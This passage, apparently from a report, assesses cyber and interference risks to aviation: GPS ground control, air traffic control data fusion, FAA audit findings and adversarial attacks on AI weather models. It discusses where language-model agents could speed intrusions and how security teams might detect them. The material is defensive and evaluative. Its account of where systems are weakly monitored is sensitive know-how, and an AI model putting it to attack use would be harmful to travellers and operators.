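If the ground control system stopped working, the satellites would continue to broadcast using the last data they had received, and their errors would grow as the clocks drifted. A clock that runs fast by one part in ten trillion gains 8.6 billionths of a second in a day, which adds about 2.6 metres to the measured distance. False data would be more dangerous than no data, because a satellite could broadcast a large error as soon as it received one.

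The Space Force had planned to replace both systems with the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), which was also supposed to have stronger protection against cyberattacks. It accepted OCX from the manufacturer, Raytheon, in July 2025 after years of factory testing, with some problems still unresolved. Engineers found many more when they tested it with the satellites, the rest of the ground equipment and receivers. According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), the problems would have put existing military and civilian GPS capabilities at risk.

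The Pentagon's senior acquisition official cancelled the OCX programme on 17 April 2026. It had cost about $6.27 billion by January, including government testing and support. The Space Force compared the work remaining on OCX with what AEP could already do and decided to continue the upgrades it has been making to AEP for the past ten years.

Nobody has reported that a cyberattack caused the cancellation. The Space Force did not discuss cyber protection when it explained the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether OCX's cyber protection worked or how much of it AEP's upgrades already provide. Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program* notes that GPS now depends on a ground architecture older than its newest generation of satellites. It is also unclear how the Space Force will deliver better resistance to jamming, a more robust military signal and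 new timing services.

AEP's age is weak evidence about its security. An old system may contain old weaknesses, but its owner may also have isolated it well and repaired it many times. The military has good reasons not to publish the details, so outsiders have little basis for calling AEP easy or hard to break into.

Public evidence supports only a limited conclusion about language models. AISI's results suggest that the best models could help an intruder in ordinary office networks, including those of a contractor or supplier. To send a command to a satellite from there, the intruder would have to get past whatever barriers the military has built and understand rare software that models have probably learned little about. None of the tests by AISI, Booz Allen or the academic groups used a satellite control system. The operators also monitor the satellites' signals continuously, so they have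 a chance to notice and replace a false correction.

### How receivers and crews can protect themselves

*Authentication* lets a receiver check where a navigation message came from. Galileo now offers this on its free civil signal. The satellite sends a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, then reveals the key a little later. The receiver uses the key to check that the code matches the message. A forger cannot calculate the right code in time, because the key is still secret when the message arrives.

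Authentication protects a receiver only if the manufacturer has built in the check, and Marata and colleagues write that cryptographic protection is not yet widespread. It does not protect against jamming, and it cannot reliably reject a genuine signal that an attacker has recorded or relayed, because the code is still valid. A receiver with an accurate clock may, however, detect that such a signal is late.

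*Consistency checks* do not require any change to the satellites. A receiver needs four satellites to find its position, so every further one provides a spare equation:

spare checks = satellites in view − 4

With five satellites, a receiver can detect that one measurement does not fit the others, and with six it can usually identify which one is wrong. This helps against a single faulty satellite, including one that has received bad data from the ground, but it helps less against spoofing, because false signals from one source can be consistent with each other. The receiver then has to compare the signals with something the spoofer does not control, such as the inertial system, its own clock or a ground beacon. Clements and colleagues report that comparisons with inertial sensors can detect spoofing quickly and reliably.

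Receivers that use several satellite systems would also help if GPS's control network failed, because the European Union runs Galileo separately. They protect less against noise that covers all the systems' frequencies at once.

Machine learning can help recognise interference. Marata and colleagues cite one system that identified types of interference correctly about 99 per cent of the time and another that averaged 95 per cent across nine sources. These systems do well on data similar to their training data but may fail on new kinds of interference.

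Replacing the receivers in an airliner is slow and expensive, so two German organisations, the manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS and the aerospace centre DLR, are developing an additional device called JASPER. It is meant to detect jamming and spoofing and show a warning on the crew's electronic flight bag, the tablet or similar device that holds their charts and documents. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports that the developers presented the results of the first phase in October and are starting with the Airbus A320. JASPER would not restore a lost signal, but it could warn the crew sooner that a signal is false. It would also record interference, which could help others map it.

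### Finding the source and keeping backups

Satellites in low orbit can locate a transmitter on the ground. The frequency a satellite receives changes as it passes the transmitter, like the pitch of a passing siren, and the pattern of the change depends on where the transmitter is. Spoofers make this harder by imitating the changing frequencies of real satellites. Clements and colleagues developed a way to remove the imitated changes and tested it with the company Spire Global, using transmissions from a known ground station. Members of the team had earlier used a pair of satellites to locate more than 30 sources of interference across the Near East.

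Police can switch off a private transmitter once they find it, but they can't do the same to a foreign army's. According to Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, international radio rules largely exempt military use. IATA complains that some states continue to jam and spoof international flights despite requests from the UN's aviation agency to stop. Knowing where the interference is still helps, because airlines can plan around the area and crews can prepare.

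In the United States, GAO found that the FAA has no defined capability to detect all radio threats in real time, so it can investigate many incidents only after someone reports them. FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason. Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined. The Department of Transportation, responding for the FAA, accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which include continuous monitoring.

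Independent backups protect a flight even if nobody finds the transmitter, and regardless of whether its operator is a soldier, a criminal or someone helped by a language model. The RNT Foundation wants governments to build additional navigation and timing systems that are much harder to disrupt. EASA wants airlines to make sure that crews have procedures that do not rely on GNSS. Existing landing systems and beacons make such procedures possible, but they also require enough controllers, because an aircraft that cannot navigate by itself takes more of a controller's time.

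In July 2026, EASA revised its guidance on GPS interference. It now asks air traffic control to ensure sufficient capacity (EASA, 2026). The revision also adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference, extends training requirements and brings in electronic flight bags. It draws on recent incidents and on work with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

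Under European guidance, airlines no longer need to report jamming to the authorities if it had no effect on safety, because ADS-B data already show most of it, but they should still report every spoofing event. A future drop in jamming reports could therefore mean only that airlines are reporting less of it.

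## Air traffic control and airport radar

When satellite navigation fails, a crew can ask an air traffic controller for headings, provided the controller knows where the aircraft is. Controllers get that position from radars, ADS-B receivers and the computers that merge their data. Interfering with those computers would take hacking skill. But in the best documented incidents, the computers that failed were in offices, at check-in desks and in a system for sending notices to pilots. No account of those incidents reports a false radar picture.

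### How the controller's picture is made

Several radars and ADS-B receivers usually cover a busy area. Each reports the aircraft it detects, and a computer converts the reports to positions on one map. The computer then matches reports that belong to the same aircraft. It predicts each known aircraft's position from its last position and speed, and assigns a new report to that aircraft if the report falls close to the prediction. A long-range radar may take about 12 seconds to turn once, while an airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 2.7 kilometres. ADS-B reports arrive about once a second and update the aircraft's position between radar detections. The computer also adds the callsign and route from the flight plan, and the controller sees a moving symbol with a label.

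Some systems display the best source for each area. Others calculate an average that gives more weight to the more precise source. If a radar has a typical error r and ADS-B has a typical error a, a standard formula is

combined position = (radar position / r² + ADS-B position / a²) / (1 / r² + 1 / a²)

Averaging radar and ADS-B positions makes the result more precise when the data are sound, but does little to protect against false data. If the radar has a hypothetical error of 200 metres and ADS-B one of 50 metres, ADS-B gets 16 times the radar's weight in the average, or about 94 per cent of the total. If a spoofed GNSS signal then shifts the ADS-B position by 5 kilometres, the average is wrong by 4.7 kilometres even though the radar is right.

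The computer therefore has to compare the sources before it averages them. With these errors, the two positions should typically differ by about √(200² + 50²) ≈ 206 metres. A difference of 5 kilometres is 24 times as large, so the computer can set the ADS-B report aside or warn the controller. A false shift of a few hundred metres might pass the comparison, but it would matter less because controllers using radar commonly keep aircraft at the same altitude three or five nautical miles (5.6 or 9.3 kilometres) apart.

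### Barriers between networks

Two of the FAA's four operating environments, mission critical and mission essential, support flights. According to GAO, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization manages the security of both, and a different office protects the administrative environment.

The barriers between the environments cannot be complete, because airlines have to send in flight plans, forecasters have to send in weather data, and controllers exchange messages with aircraft. Each exchange needs a controlled opening. ADS-B reports arrive by radio, so a network barrier cannot verify the positions they give, and these have to be checked against radar. As with the GPS control system, outsiders have little information about how strong the barriers are.

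### When a source is missing or false

If one radar fails, a neighbouring radar may still cover much of the area, and ADS-B continues to work. But these sources are not completely independent. If an aircraft's transponder fails, controllers can lose both its secondary radar and ADS-B data, leaving only primary radar where the area has it.

A controller who doubts a symbol on the radar display can also radio the crew to ask for their altitude and position, or tell them to turn and watch whether the symbol turns too. An intruder would have to anticipate that instruction, or match it in real time, to keep a false display believable. Airliners also carry collision-avoidance equipment that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft without using the ground system.

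These checks matter most if an intruder alters the computer that merges the data. Comparing radar with ADS-B does not help if the display then shows different data. The controller would need information from outside that computer, such as a separate backup display, a neighbouring control centre or the crews themselves.

If controllers stop trusting the radar picture, they can separate aircraft by time, altitude and reported position, as they do over the ocean, but this takes far more space. Ten minutes is a common spacing without radar, and an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 133 kilometres in that time, about 14 times the five-nautical-mile radar minimum. Controllers therefore have to cut traffic by holding departures on the ground and sending aircraft already in the air around the area or to other airports. These procedures protect passengers but cause delays and cancellations,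 so an attacker who only wants disruption might succeed without endangering an aircraft.

In May 2024 the FAA held a discussion exercise about a cyber incident affecting several air traffic systems. In September it ran a more realistic test to find out whether it could keep operating and what minimum equipment it would need to do so safely. Both exercises led to recommendations. GAO's account of them does not show how well the FAA would cope with a real attack.

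### The inspector general's audit

In an audit dated 1 April 2026, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined 45 of the FAA's "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects. The systems handle automation, surveillance and flight services, communications, navigation and weather, according to AIN's *Govt Watchdog Finds Security Gaps in Key ATC Systems* (2026).

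A summary in HSToday's *OIG* gives the main results. The FAA had chosen the safeguards for 15 of the 45 systems from an outdated version of the federal standards. It had also not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 required safeguards, or controls, across all 45:

1,836 / 16,245 = 11.3%

That is an average of about 41 incomplete controls out of 361 per system. The average does not show how the gaps are distributed, and some gaps will matter far more than others.

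Part of the shortfall arose because the FAA raised its requirements. An earlier audit by DOT OIG, the inspector general's office, found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had until recently rated all its systems as low or moderate impact, including many that provide safety-critical services. By August 2021 the FAA had moved the 45 systems to the highest category, which requires more controls. The new rating exposed gaps that the old one had hidden, but the FAA has had several years since to close them.

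The count of 1,836 gaps is also uncertain because it comes from the FAA's own records. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that 38 of the 45 systems lacked up-to-date documentation and that the records listed some controls as implemented when they did not meet the requirements. The true number of gaps could therefore be higher, or it could be lower if the records omit controls that engineers have since installed.

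The inspector general also found that the FAA was not fully using the Department of Transportation's official system to track known weaknesses. The FAA recorded them in an internal tool and copied them across by hand, which caused delays. According to AVweb's *FAA Audit*, the FAA was monitoring some of these weaknesses itself, but the rest of the department could not fully see them. This made the department less likely to notice when several agencies shared the same weakness.

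The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. According to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*, it said many systems would need major modifications or replacement. *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, rejects this explanation because the FAA was also working to outdated standards. The objection is fair about paperwork, since the FAA can keep accurate records without new radar. It is weaker about the missing controls, because some old equipment may be unable to run modern protection. The FAA accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by 31 December 2026.

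### Missing controls and usable ways in

A control can be technical, such as a limit on who may log in, or organisational, such as a check on suppliers. The inspector general mentions penetration testing, a control in which the owner hires specialists to try to break in. Without this test, the owner knows less about the system, but the lack of a test doesn't create a weakness that an intruder could use.

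A missing technical control helps an intruder only if the intruder can reach the system, the system has a weakness that the control would have blocked, and no other safeguard stands in the way. The FAA made a similar argument to GAO about gaps in the oversight of privileged accounts, which have wider permissions than ordinary ones. It said the risk was low, the systems could not support the required controls, and other safeguards made up for their absence. Accepting a risk on those grounds can be legitimate, but the decision needs regular review, and the FAA did not show GAO that it had reviewed this one within the year its own memo allowed.

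The audit also does not show that the systems are 88.7 per cent secure. An intruder may need only one gap, and an otherwise well-protected system can fail if the missing control is the important one.

The inspector general concluded that the systems "may be vulnerable" to attacks with severe or catastrophic effects. FDD goes further and says the audit makes clear that an intrusion through the documented gaps could be at least as disruptive as the worst recent failure of an FAA system. The auditors reviewed records and interviewed officials, but the published accounts do not describe any attempt to break in. The audit gives good reason to fix the gaps, but it contains no estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed.

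FDD and AVweb also state that GAO found 105 of the FAA's 138 air traffic systems "unsustainable" in 2024. GAO's *FAA Actions Are Urgently Needed to Modernize Aging Air Traffic Control Systems* reports that the FAA itself rated 51 systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, for reasons such as the availability of spare parts. Such systems are hard to keep running and probably hard to upgrade, but not necessarily easy to break into.

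### GAO's findings in July 2026

GAO found that, as of February 2026, the FAA had fully implemented three of its cybersecurity strategy's seven objectives for protecting networks and systems.

| Objective | GAO's rating | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Fully implemented | New procedures for distributing threat reports inside and outside the FAA |
| Monitoring, detection and response | Partially implemented | Near-real-time monitoring still missing on some systems |
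| Control of privileged accounts | Partially implemented | Over 99% compliance with stronger login checks, but gaps in reviewing these accounts |
| Detecting and reducing threats | Fully implemented | Penetration tests on 21 high-value systems |
| Research | Fully implemented | Projects on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks |
| Following current federal standards | Partially implemented | A current security assessment for only one of eight systems examined |
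| Zero trust | Partially implemented | No update to the plan since August 2023 |

The rating for monitoring is the most relevant to tests of language models, because those tests mostly ran without defenders. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the FAA had no near-real-time cyber monitoring on 62 of 85 systems, because of concerns about air traffic and safety. FAA officials told GAO that 20 of the 62 now have it, one is out of service and six cannot have it for technical reasons or will soon be retired. The FAA was still working on the other 35. By this account, 43 of the original 85, or about half, have such monitoring:

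(85 − 62) + 20 = 43

An air traffic control system without security monitoring may still have other protection, and technicians may notice when equipment malfunctions. But an intruder would probably have more time to act than on a system whose alarms reach a security team within minutes.

The result for security assessments comes from a sample of only eight systems. Two were operating without ever having received an initial authorisation, four had missed their annual assessment, and one had missed both the annual assessment and the full renewal due every three years. GAO chose most of the systems at random, but from separate groups that included systems the FAA already considered unsustainable. The sample is good evidence that the FAA doesn't follow its own process consistently, but the proportion with lapses, seven out of eight, is not an estimate for all FAA systems.

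A *zero trust* network checks every person, device and program before granting access, even those already inside the network, and keeps checking afterwards. This could limit the damage from a stolen password, which is useful against agents that move quickly from one machine to the next. The FAA's plan for adopting zero trust fully followed three of the seven steps that NIST recommends. It did not fully explain how the FAA would identify everyone and everything using its networks, or trace how data flows through them. It also lacked detailed steps for the research and development environment. FAA officials said they would address the missing practices in an update due by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

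GAO was more positive about the rules for avionics and ground systems, which cover all the main practices it looked for. When a new aircraft design has unusual network connections, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them to the FAA's satisfaction and show in tests that the protections work. These rules may partly explain why no one has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, although someone may have tried and failed.

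The FAA left objectives unfinished partly because it had no comprehensive way of tracking them. Each FAA office involved was supposed to have its own plan, but only one could show GAO that it was monitoring its progress. In March 2026 the FAA adopted a new strategy with a central plan and performance measures, and the Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendations.

### What three failures did to flights

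In 2024 attackers broke into the administrative IT of Deutsche Flugsicherung, the state-owned company that runs German air traffic control. Air traffic control continued as normal. The company told Martin that flight safety was fully guaranteed and that it was still investigating whether the attackers had obtained any data (*German air traffic control agency confirms cyberattack, says operations unaffected*).

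German media soon suspected APT28, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. In December 2025 the German government said it was certain that the group had carried out the attack and that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible (Connor, 2025, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*). The government cited intelligence findings, which outsiders cannot check, and Russia called the accusation baseless. If the government is right, a capable state service got into an air traffic provider's office network without affecting flights. The attackers may have wanted only information, so this doesn't show that they tried and failed to reach the control systems.

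A year later, criminals caused far more trouble without attacking air traffic control. On 19 September 2025, ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays, disabled check-in software used by several European airports. Collins Aerospace, part of the American company RTX, supplied the check-in software. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to investors, states that the software let airlines share check-in desks and gates and ran on customers' networks. Airports switched to backup or manual processes.

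The effect varied by airport. Early on, the German broadcaster DW quoted a count of 29 cancelled arrivals and departures across Heathrow, Berlin and Brussels, which together had 1,105 departures scheduled that Saturday. Brussels was the worst affected. According to Travel Tomorrow, airlines cancelled 25 of 234 departures there on Saturday (11 per cent) and 50 of 257 flights on Sunday (19 per cent). Airways' *Cyberattack Cripples European Airports* reports that only 42 per cent of Brussels departures left within an hour of schedule, compared with two-thirds in Berlin, where airlines cancelled fewer than 2 per cent.

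The disruption in Brussels lasted more than a week. The Brussels Times' *No more cancellations expected at Brussels Airport on Monday* (2025) reports that airlines cancelled about 10 per cent of flights in the later days, before normal service resumed. The airport still handled 1 per cent more passengers that month than in September 2024 (Brussels Airport, 2025). British police arrested a man in connection with the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

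The accidental failure in the United States in January 2023 was larger than either attack. A contractor's mistake left a corrupted file in the database of the system that sends safety notices to pilots, such as warnings of a closed runway. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for the first time since 11 September 2001. Nearly 10,000 flights were late, according to FDD; the FAA now handles more than 44,000 flights a day.

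The notice system does not guide aircraft or display their positions to controllers, but its failure stopped traffic because every flight needed its information and no adequate substitute was ready. An attacker who does not understand radar could in principle cause similar disruption through a shared system like this one. Britain has had comparable problems. A system failure in August 2023 cost airlines $135 million, and radar problems affected several airports, including Heathrow, in 2025, according to DW.

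None of these accounts mentions a language model. But the German and check-in attacks show which organisations around air traffic control an intruder can reach, and both attacks began in the kind of computing environment where language models perform best.

### What a model could speed up

A model could probably help an attacker most in an office network like the one in the German attack. Agents like those that solved AISI's Zero Energy range could save an intruder much of the work of surveying the network, writing scripts and sorting stolen documents. A model could also help in an attack through a supplier's software, because one attacker could use several agents to examine many customers' networks at once. On the evidence so far, the likely results of such attacks are stolen data, queues and cancelled flights.

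Language models have more difficulty speeding up an attacker's access to the computers that process radar data. A model may find a connection to them if one exists, as Claude found one at the water utility in Monterrey. Otherwise, the attacker needs an insider or physical access to the equipment. Models can help write a convincing message to an employee, but it works only if the employee responds.

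Some air traffic systems are rare and decades old, with little public documentation, so models would probably have even more trouble with them than with the unfamiliar controllers in PLCBench. Their obscurity offers less protection if an intruder has already entered an office network where the manuals are stored, because a model can read thousands of pages quickly.

The FAA is also replacing the old equipment. FedScoop reports that teams have begun to remove copper lines and ageing radars, and FDD writes that the agency has promised a new air traffic control system by the end of 2028. New equipment is easier to monitor and repair, and engineers can build security in from the start, but it will also tend to use standard software and networks, which models handle well. In 2015, GAO was already examining the move from older systems to a modern shared network. As the work proceeds, the rarity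 of the old equipment will probably protect the system less, so the FAA needs to close the gaps in monitoring and access control before it connects the new equipment.

Human oversight limits a model in two ways. A security team may notice the intrusion, because even GPT-6 Astra showed little improvement at evasion in Irregular's tests, though this limit is weaker on systems without near-real-time monitoring. Controllers and crews may also notice the effect of the attack. The agent cannot directly tell whether a controller believes a false aircraft position, and the first sign of failure might be a radio call it cannot hear, in which the controller asks the crew where they are.

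AISI's ranges cannot measure that limit, because they have no controllers. A better test would give agents access to a copy of a radar processing system while working controllers handled simulated traffic and a security team watched the network. Researchers could record how far the agents got and how long people took to notice. The FAA already runs cyber exercises in its own test facility, so it could run such a test without touching a radar in use.

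## Weather data and forecasts

An airport forecast draws on readings from thousands of instruments in many countries. An attacker can therefore interfere with the data in many places, though forecasters also have many readings to compare. In the best documented incidents, an American agency lost two days of satellite data while dealing with an intruder, and a thermometer at a Paris airport gave readings that led to a police complaint. Researchers have also shown that small changes to the data can produce badly wrong forecasts. Their experiments attacked AI weather models, which learn from past weather rather than text, and did not use language models.

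### From a reading to an airport forecast

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites send their readings to forecasting centres. One of the largest is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF's *Observations*, the centre receives 800 million observations each day, and 60 million are available to its forecasting system after quality control. Centres also remove duplicates and thin out satellite data where they have more than they can use, so the excluded readings are not all faulty.

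Isaksen's (2013) training slides for users of ECMWF forecasts list several of the checks. The centre ignores instruments with a record of bad data. It checks that a ship's reported positions form a plausible track and that related measurements, such as pressure and temperature at different heights, are physically consistent. It also compares each observation with a recent short forecast for the same place and time, and can reject one that differs too much. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature, so the centre calculates the radiation the satellite would have measured if the short forecast were right and compares that with the actual measurement.

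The next step, data assimilation, merges the accepted observations with the short forecast to give the forecast model its starting point. The more precise source gets more weight, as when a computer averages radar and ADS-B positions. Suppose the short forecast for a station is 17 degrees, a sensor there reads 22, and both typically err by one degree. Errors of that size would rarely produce a gap of 5 degrees, so the centre would probably reject the reading after comparing it with the short forecast. A false reading of 17.5 would pass, but it would move the starting value by only a quarter of a degree, because the two sources have equal weight.

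The model then calculates the weather for the following days. Forecasters at a local office combine its results with the latest readings to write the airport forecast, and in the United States they normally issue a new one every six hours. Crews and airport staff also use some readings, such as the current temperature at the airport, without a forecast model in between.

### Missing data and false data

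Missing data is much easier to notice than false data. A forecasting centre expects each feed at a certain time, so an interruption leaves an obvious gap, whereas a false reading arrives on time and in the right format.

The harm from a gap in weather data depends on how much is missing and for how long. In trials described in ECMWF slides (2014), researchers removed all satellite data from the centre's 2007 forecasting system. This shortened the useful range of forecasts by roughly three-quarters of a day in the northern hemisphere and three days in the southern. The north has more land, and therefore more weather stations and balloons to fall back on.

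A 2014 intrusion at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, led to a shorter gap. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016) gives the official account. In early September, an attacker compromised three systems of NOAA's satellite service through web applications open to the internet. One of these systems distributes satellite data to the National Weather Service, the American military and forecasters abroad. The attacker also used stolen passwords to enter three other NOAA systems.

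On 20 October an unrelated attacker defaced one of the satellite service's public websites, and NOAA decided it could no longer delay containing the first intrusion. It disconnected the satellite service's systems from the internet. This stopped the distribution of data until 22 October and directly caused the loss of data from those days, which NOAA never recovered. Reconnecting took longer than necessary because the firewall had accumulated more than 16,000 rules over ten years, and staff had to rebuild the 3,100 or so that governed internet connections, although they later got by with 154.

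Forecasters noticed the gap at once and, according to Dark Reading, announced on 22 October that they were not receiving the full satellite feed and that this would affect their models. NOAA mentioned only unscheduled maintenance at the time and did not acknowledge the intrusion until November. A spokesman then said the attack had compromised four websites but not stopped the agency from delivering forecasts, according to The Maritime Executive's *NOAA Websites Fall Victim to Cyber Attacks*.

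PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014) cites a Washington Post report that long-range forecasts had become less accurate. The auditors are more cautious, writing that forecasters could not fully determine the effect. The Post also blamed hackers in China for the breach, citing unnamed officials, but NOAA did not confirm this.

The auditors do not report any altered weather data. However, NOAA could not determine everything the attacker took, because some logs were unavailable and the attacker had encrypted the stolen data. The case shows that an intruder can reach a computer that distributes satellite data, but not that anyone has used such access to falsify a forecast.

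A later audit covered the National Weather Service's operational technology, which ranges from buoys to weather radars. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *National Weather Service Should Further Strengthen Its Protection of Essential Operational Technology* (2025) examined four systems and found that the service had secured the most valuable one effectively. The other three had weaknesses in how the service managed passwords or scanned for vulnerabilities. The auditors found a strong outer barrier and ran their penetration test from inside it, so the results are better evidence of what an intruder could do after getting in than of how likely an intruder is to get in. The two audits examined different parts of NOAA, so comparing them does not show whether security improved.

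### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

On two evenings in April 2026, the temperature recorded at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4 or 5 degrees and then fell again. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped sharply. Each jump set that day's highest temperature, which the betting site Polymarket used to settle bets. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days, more than twice the usual amount for each, and one trader made over $21,000 on the second.

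Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data. This is stronger evidence of tampering than the coincidence with the bets, but it does not identify a culprit. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) wrote in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause was still unconfirmed. None of the accounts mentions a language model or a network intrusion.

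The readings stood out because only one station recorded them. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported the first jump to Météo-France the same evening. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather risk company, had set up an automatic alert for sudden changes at the station. But a second jump followed nine days later, and the bets still paid out. Comparing a reading with those from nearby stations protects only people who wait for the comparison before they act on the reading.

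Airports use temperature to calculate take-off distance and climb rate and to decide whether aircraft need frost treatment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. Warm air is thinner, so a falsely warm reading on a mild evening would make a crew allow for a longer take-off than necessary. No account of the case mentions any effect on a flight.

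### GenCast and adversarial observations

The Paris readings attracted attention because they were so unusual. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) investigated whether changes too small to notice could also spoil a forecast. They tested GenCast, an AI forecasting model from Google. It starts from the two latest states of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the next state, and then uses that prediction to forecast further ahead.

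Ordinary measurement errors do limited harm because they point in different directions and partly cancel out. Suppose a forecast depends equally on N readings, and each has an error that moves the forecast by a small amount e, either up or down. Then

typical combined effect of random errors ≈ e × √N

combined effect if every error pushes the same way = e × N

In a simplified model with N input values, deliberately chosen errors change the output √N times as much as random errors of the same size. One state of the atmosphere in the study contains more than 5 million values, so √N is about 2,200. Real forecasting models are more complicated, since some readings matter far more than others, but the simplified model explains how random noise can have little effect on a forecast while chosen errors of the same size change it greatly. An attacker with a copy of the forecasting model can calculate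 which errors to choose.

The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 1,000 most populous cities and a date in 2022 for each. They changed GenCast's starting data from two days before that date to try to produce a false forecast of wind, heat or rain in the top 1 per cent of values. They capped the added noise at 0.25 per cent of the typical error of a short forecast, which they considered less than an attacker could add through one average weather satellite.

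| Forecast | Added noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the 0.25% cap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | less than 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The change in wind alone is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. The researchers also altered data to hide real events from forecasts. In the altered forecasts, the rain from Cyclone Amphan in 2020 fell over the sea, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 no longer headed for New Orleans. In a third case, they removed a European heat wave but cooled the forecast too much. It showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10 degrees around the North Sea, which a forecaster would be unlikely to believe.

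According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the percentages describe the size of the added noise, not the share of readings altered, and the changes could affect values all over the globe.

A detection rate of 3 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a whole weather service would detect such an attack. The researchers used a statistical test that looks for an increase in the total noise. The test ignored the pattern of the changes and did not compare the forecast with a different model or with later observations. It favoured the defender in one respect, because the researchers assumed that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly, which real weather services do not. The figures also apply to the smallest change that produced a false extreme, and the larger changes in the table's third column would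 be easier to detect.

### A second study with weaker results

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack on FourCastNet, an older AI forecasting model. The researchers altered the model's input data to try to make its forecast for the next day look like the weather expected five days ahead. They got close both when they put no limits on the changes and when they changed only temperatures near the ground.

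When the researchers changed temperatures only over South America, the forecast there went wrong but did not match their target. They suspect that the model mixes information between regions, which weakens a local change. This matters for aviation because someone who wants to disrupt a particular airport needs to cause a specific error in the forecast for that location.

Arif and colleagues stress that their changes were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate. The temperature-only change had 56.5 per cent of the noise's overall size. But the noise affected all 20 of the model's variables and the attack only one, so for each value that the attack changed, the ratio is

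0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5

The changes to the altered temperatures were thus typically two and a half times as large as those the random noise would have made. The researchers did not test whether a weather service's quality control would catch these changes, and they expected a meteorologist to notice the version without limits. The GenCast study gives much stronger evidence that small changes can do harm.

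### What the experiments assume

Both studies altered the forecast's starting state after data assimilation had produced it. Someone who controls a satellite's data can alter only what goes into assimilation, where the other observations and the short forecast pull the result back towards the truth. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap but think their cap on the noise allows for it. They also expect future AI systems to work directly from raw observations, which would make the attacker's calculation easier. Neither study shows that the attack still works after data assimilation as centres do it today.

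The researchers also worked with archived weather data, so they knew the complete starting state when they calculated their changes. A real attacker would have to send false data before all the other observations had arrived, so would have to guess part of that state.

The assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the model is more realistic, because developers have published many of the leading AI forecasting models. If a model is secret, the attacker would need to learn from its forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

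New observations keep arriving after the first false ones, so an attacker would probably have to keep manipulating the data until someone acts on the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this could also help the attacker, because each short forecast carries earlier errors into the next starting state, but they did not test either possibility. The constant updates protect flights considerably. The GenCast attack changed data two days ahead, while a dispatcher can use an airport forecast that is only a few hours old and includes the latest local readings.

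Airport forecasts also cover visibility and cloud height, but neither study included attempts to falsify these. In the GenCast study, the model's grid points were up to about 110 kilometres apart, too far to represent fog on one runway. The results are more relevant to winds and storms along a flight route.

### How weather services and crews can catch errors

Comparing readings with neighbouring stations is the simplest protection against one false reading. If two stations near Charles de Gaulle had shown 16.9 and 17.1 degrees when the airport's sensor read 21.9, the average of the three would have been 18.6, but the median would have been 17.1, close to the true temperature. A second sensor elsewhere at the airport would help even more, because nearby stations can have slightly different weather.

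Comparing readings from different kinds of instruments can also expose errors. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* explains that readings from stations, balloons, aircraft and ships help reveal persistent errors in satellite data. This works well when an instrument is consistently wrong, but is less effective against small changes that average out to zero, like those in the GenCast study.

Authentication, which Galileo already offers for its navigation messages, would stop an outsider from inserting false records between a station and a forecasting centre. It would not help against someone who warms a thermometer or an operator who falsifies its own satellite's data, because the false reading would carry genuine proof of its origin. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that military and space operations use only trusted sources, with some loss of accuracy. ECMWF's trials without satellites give an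 idea of how large that loss could be if a service had to exclude much of its data.

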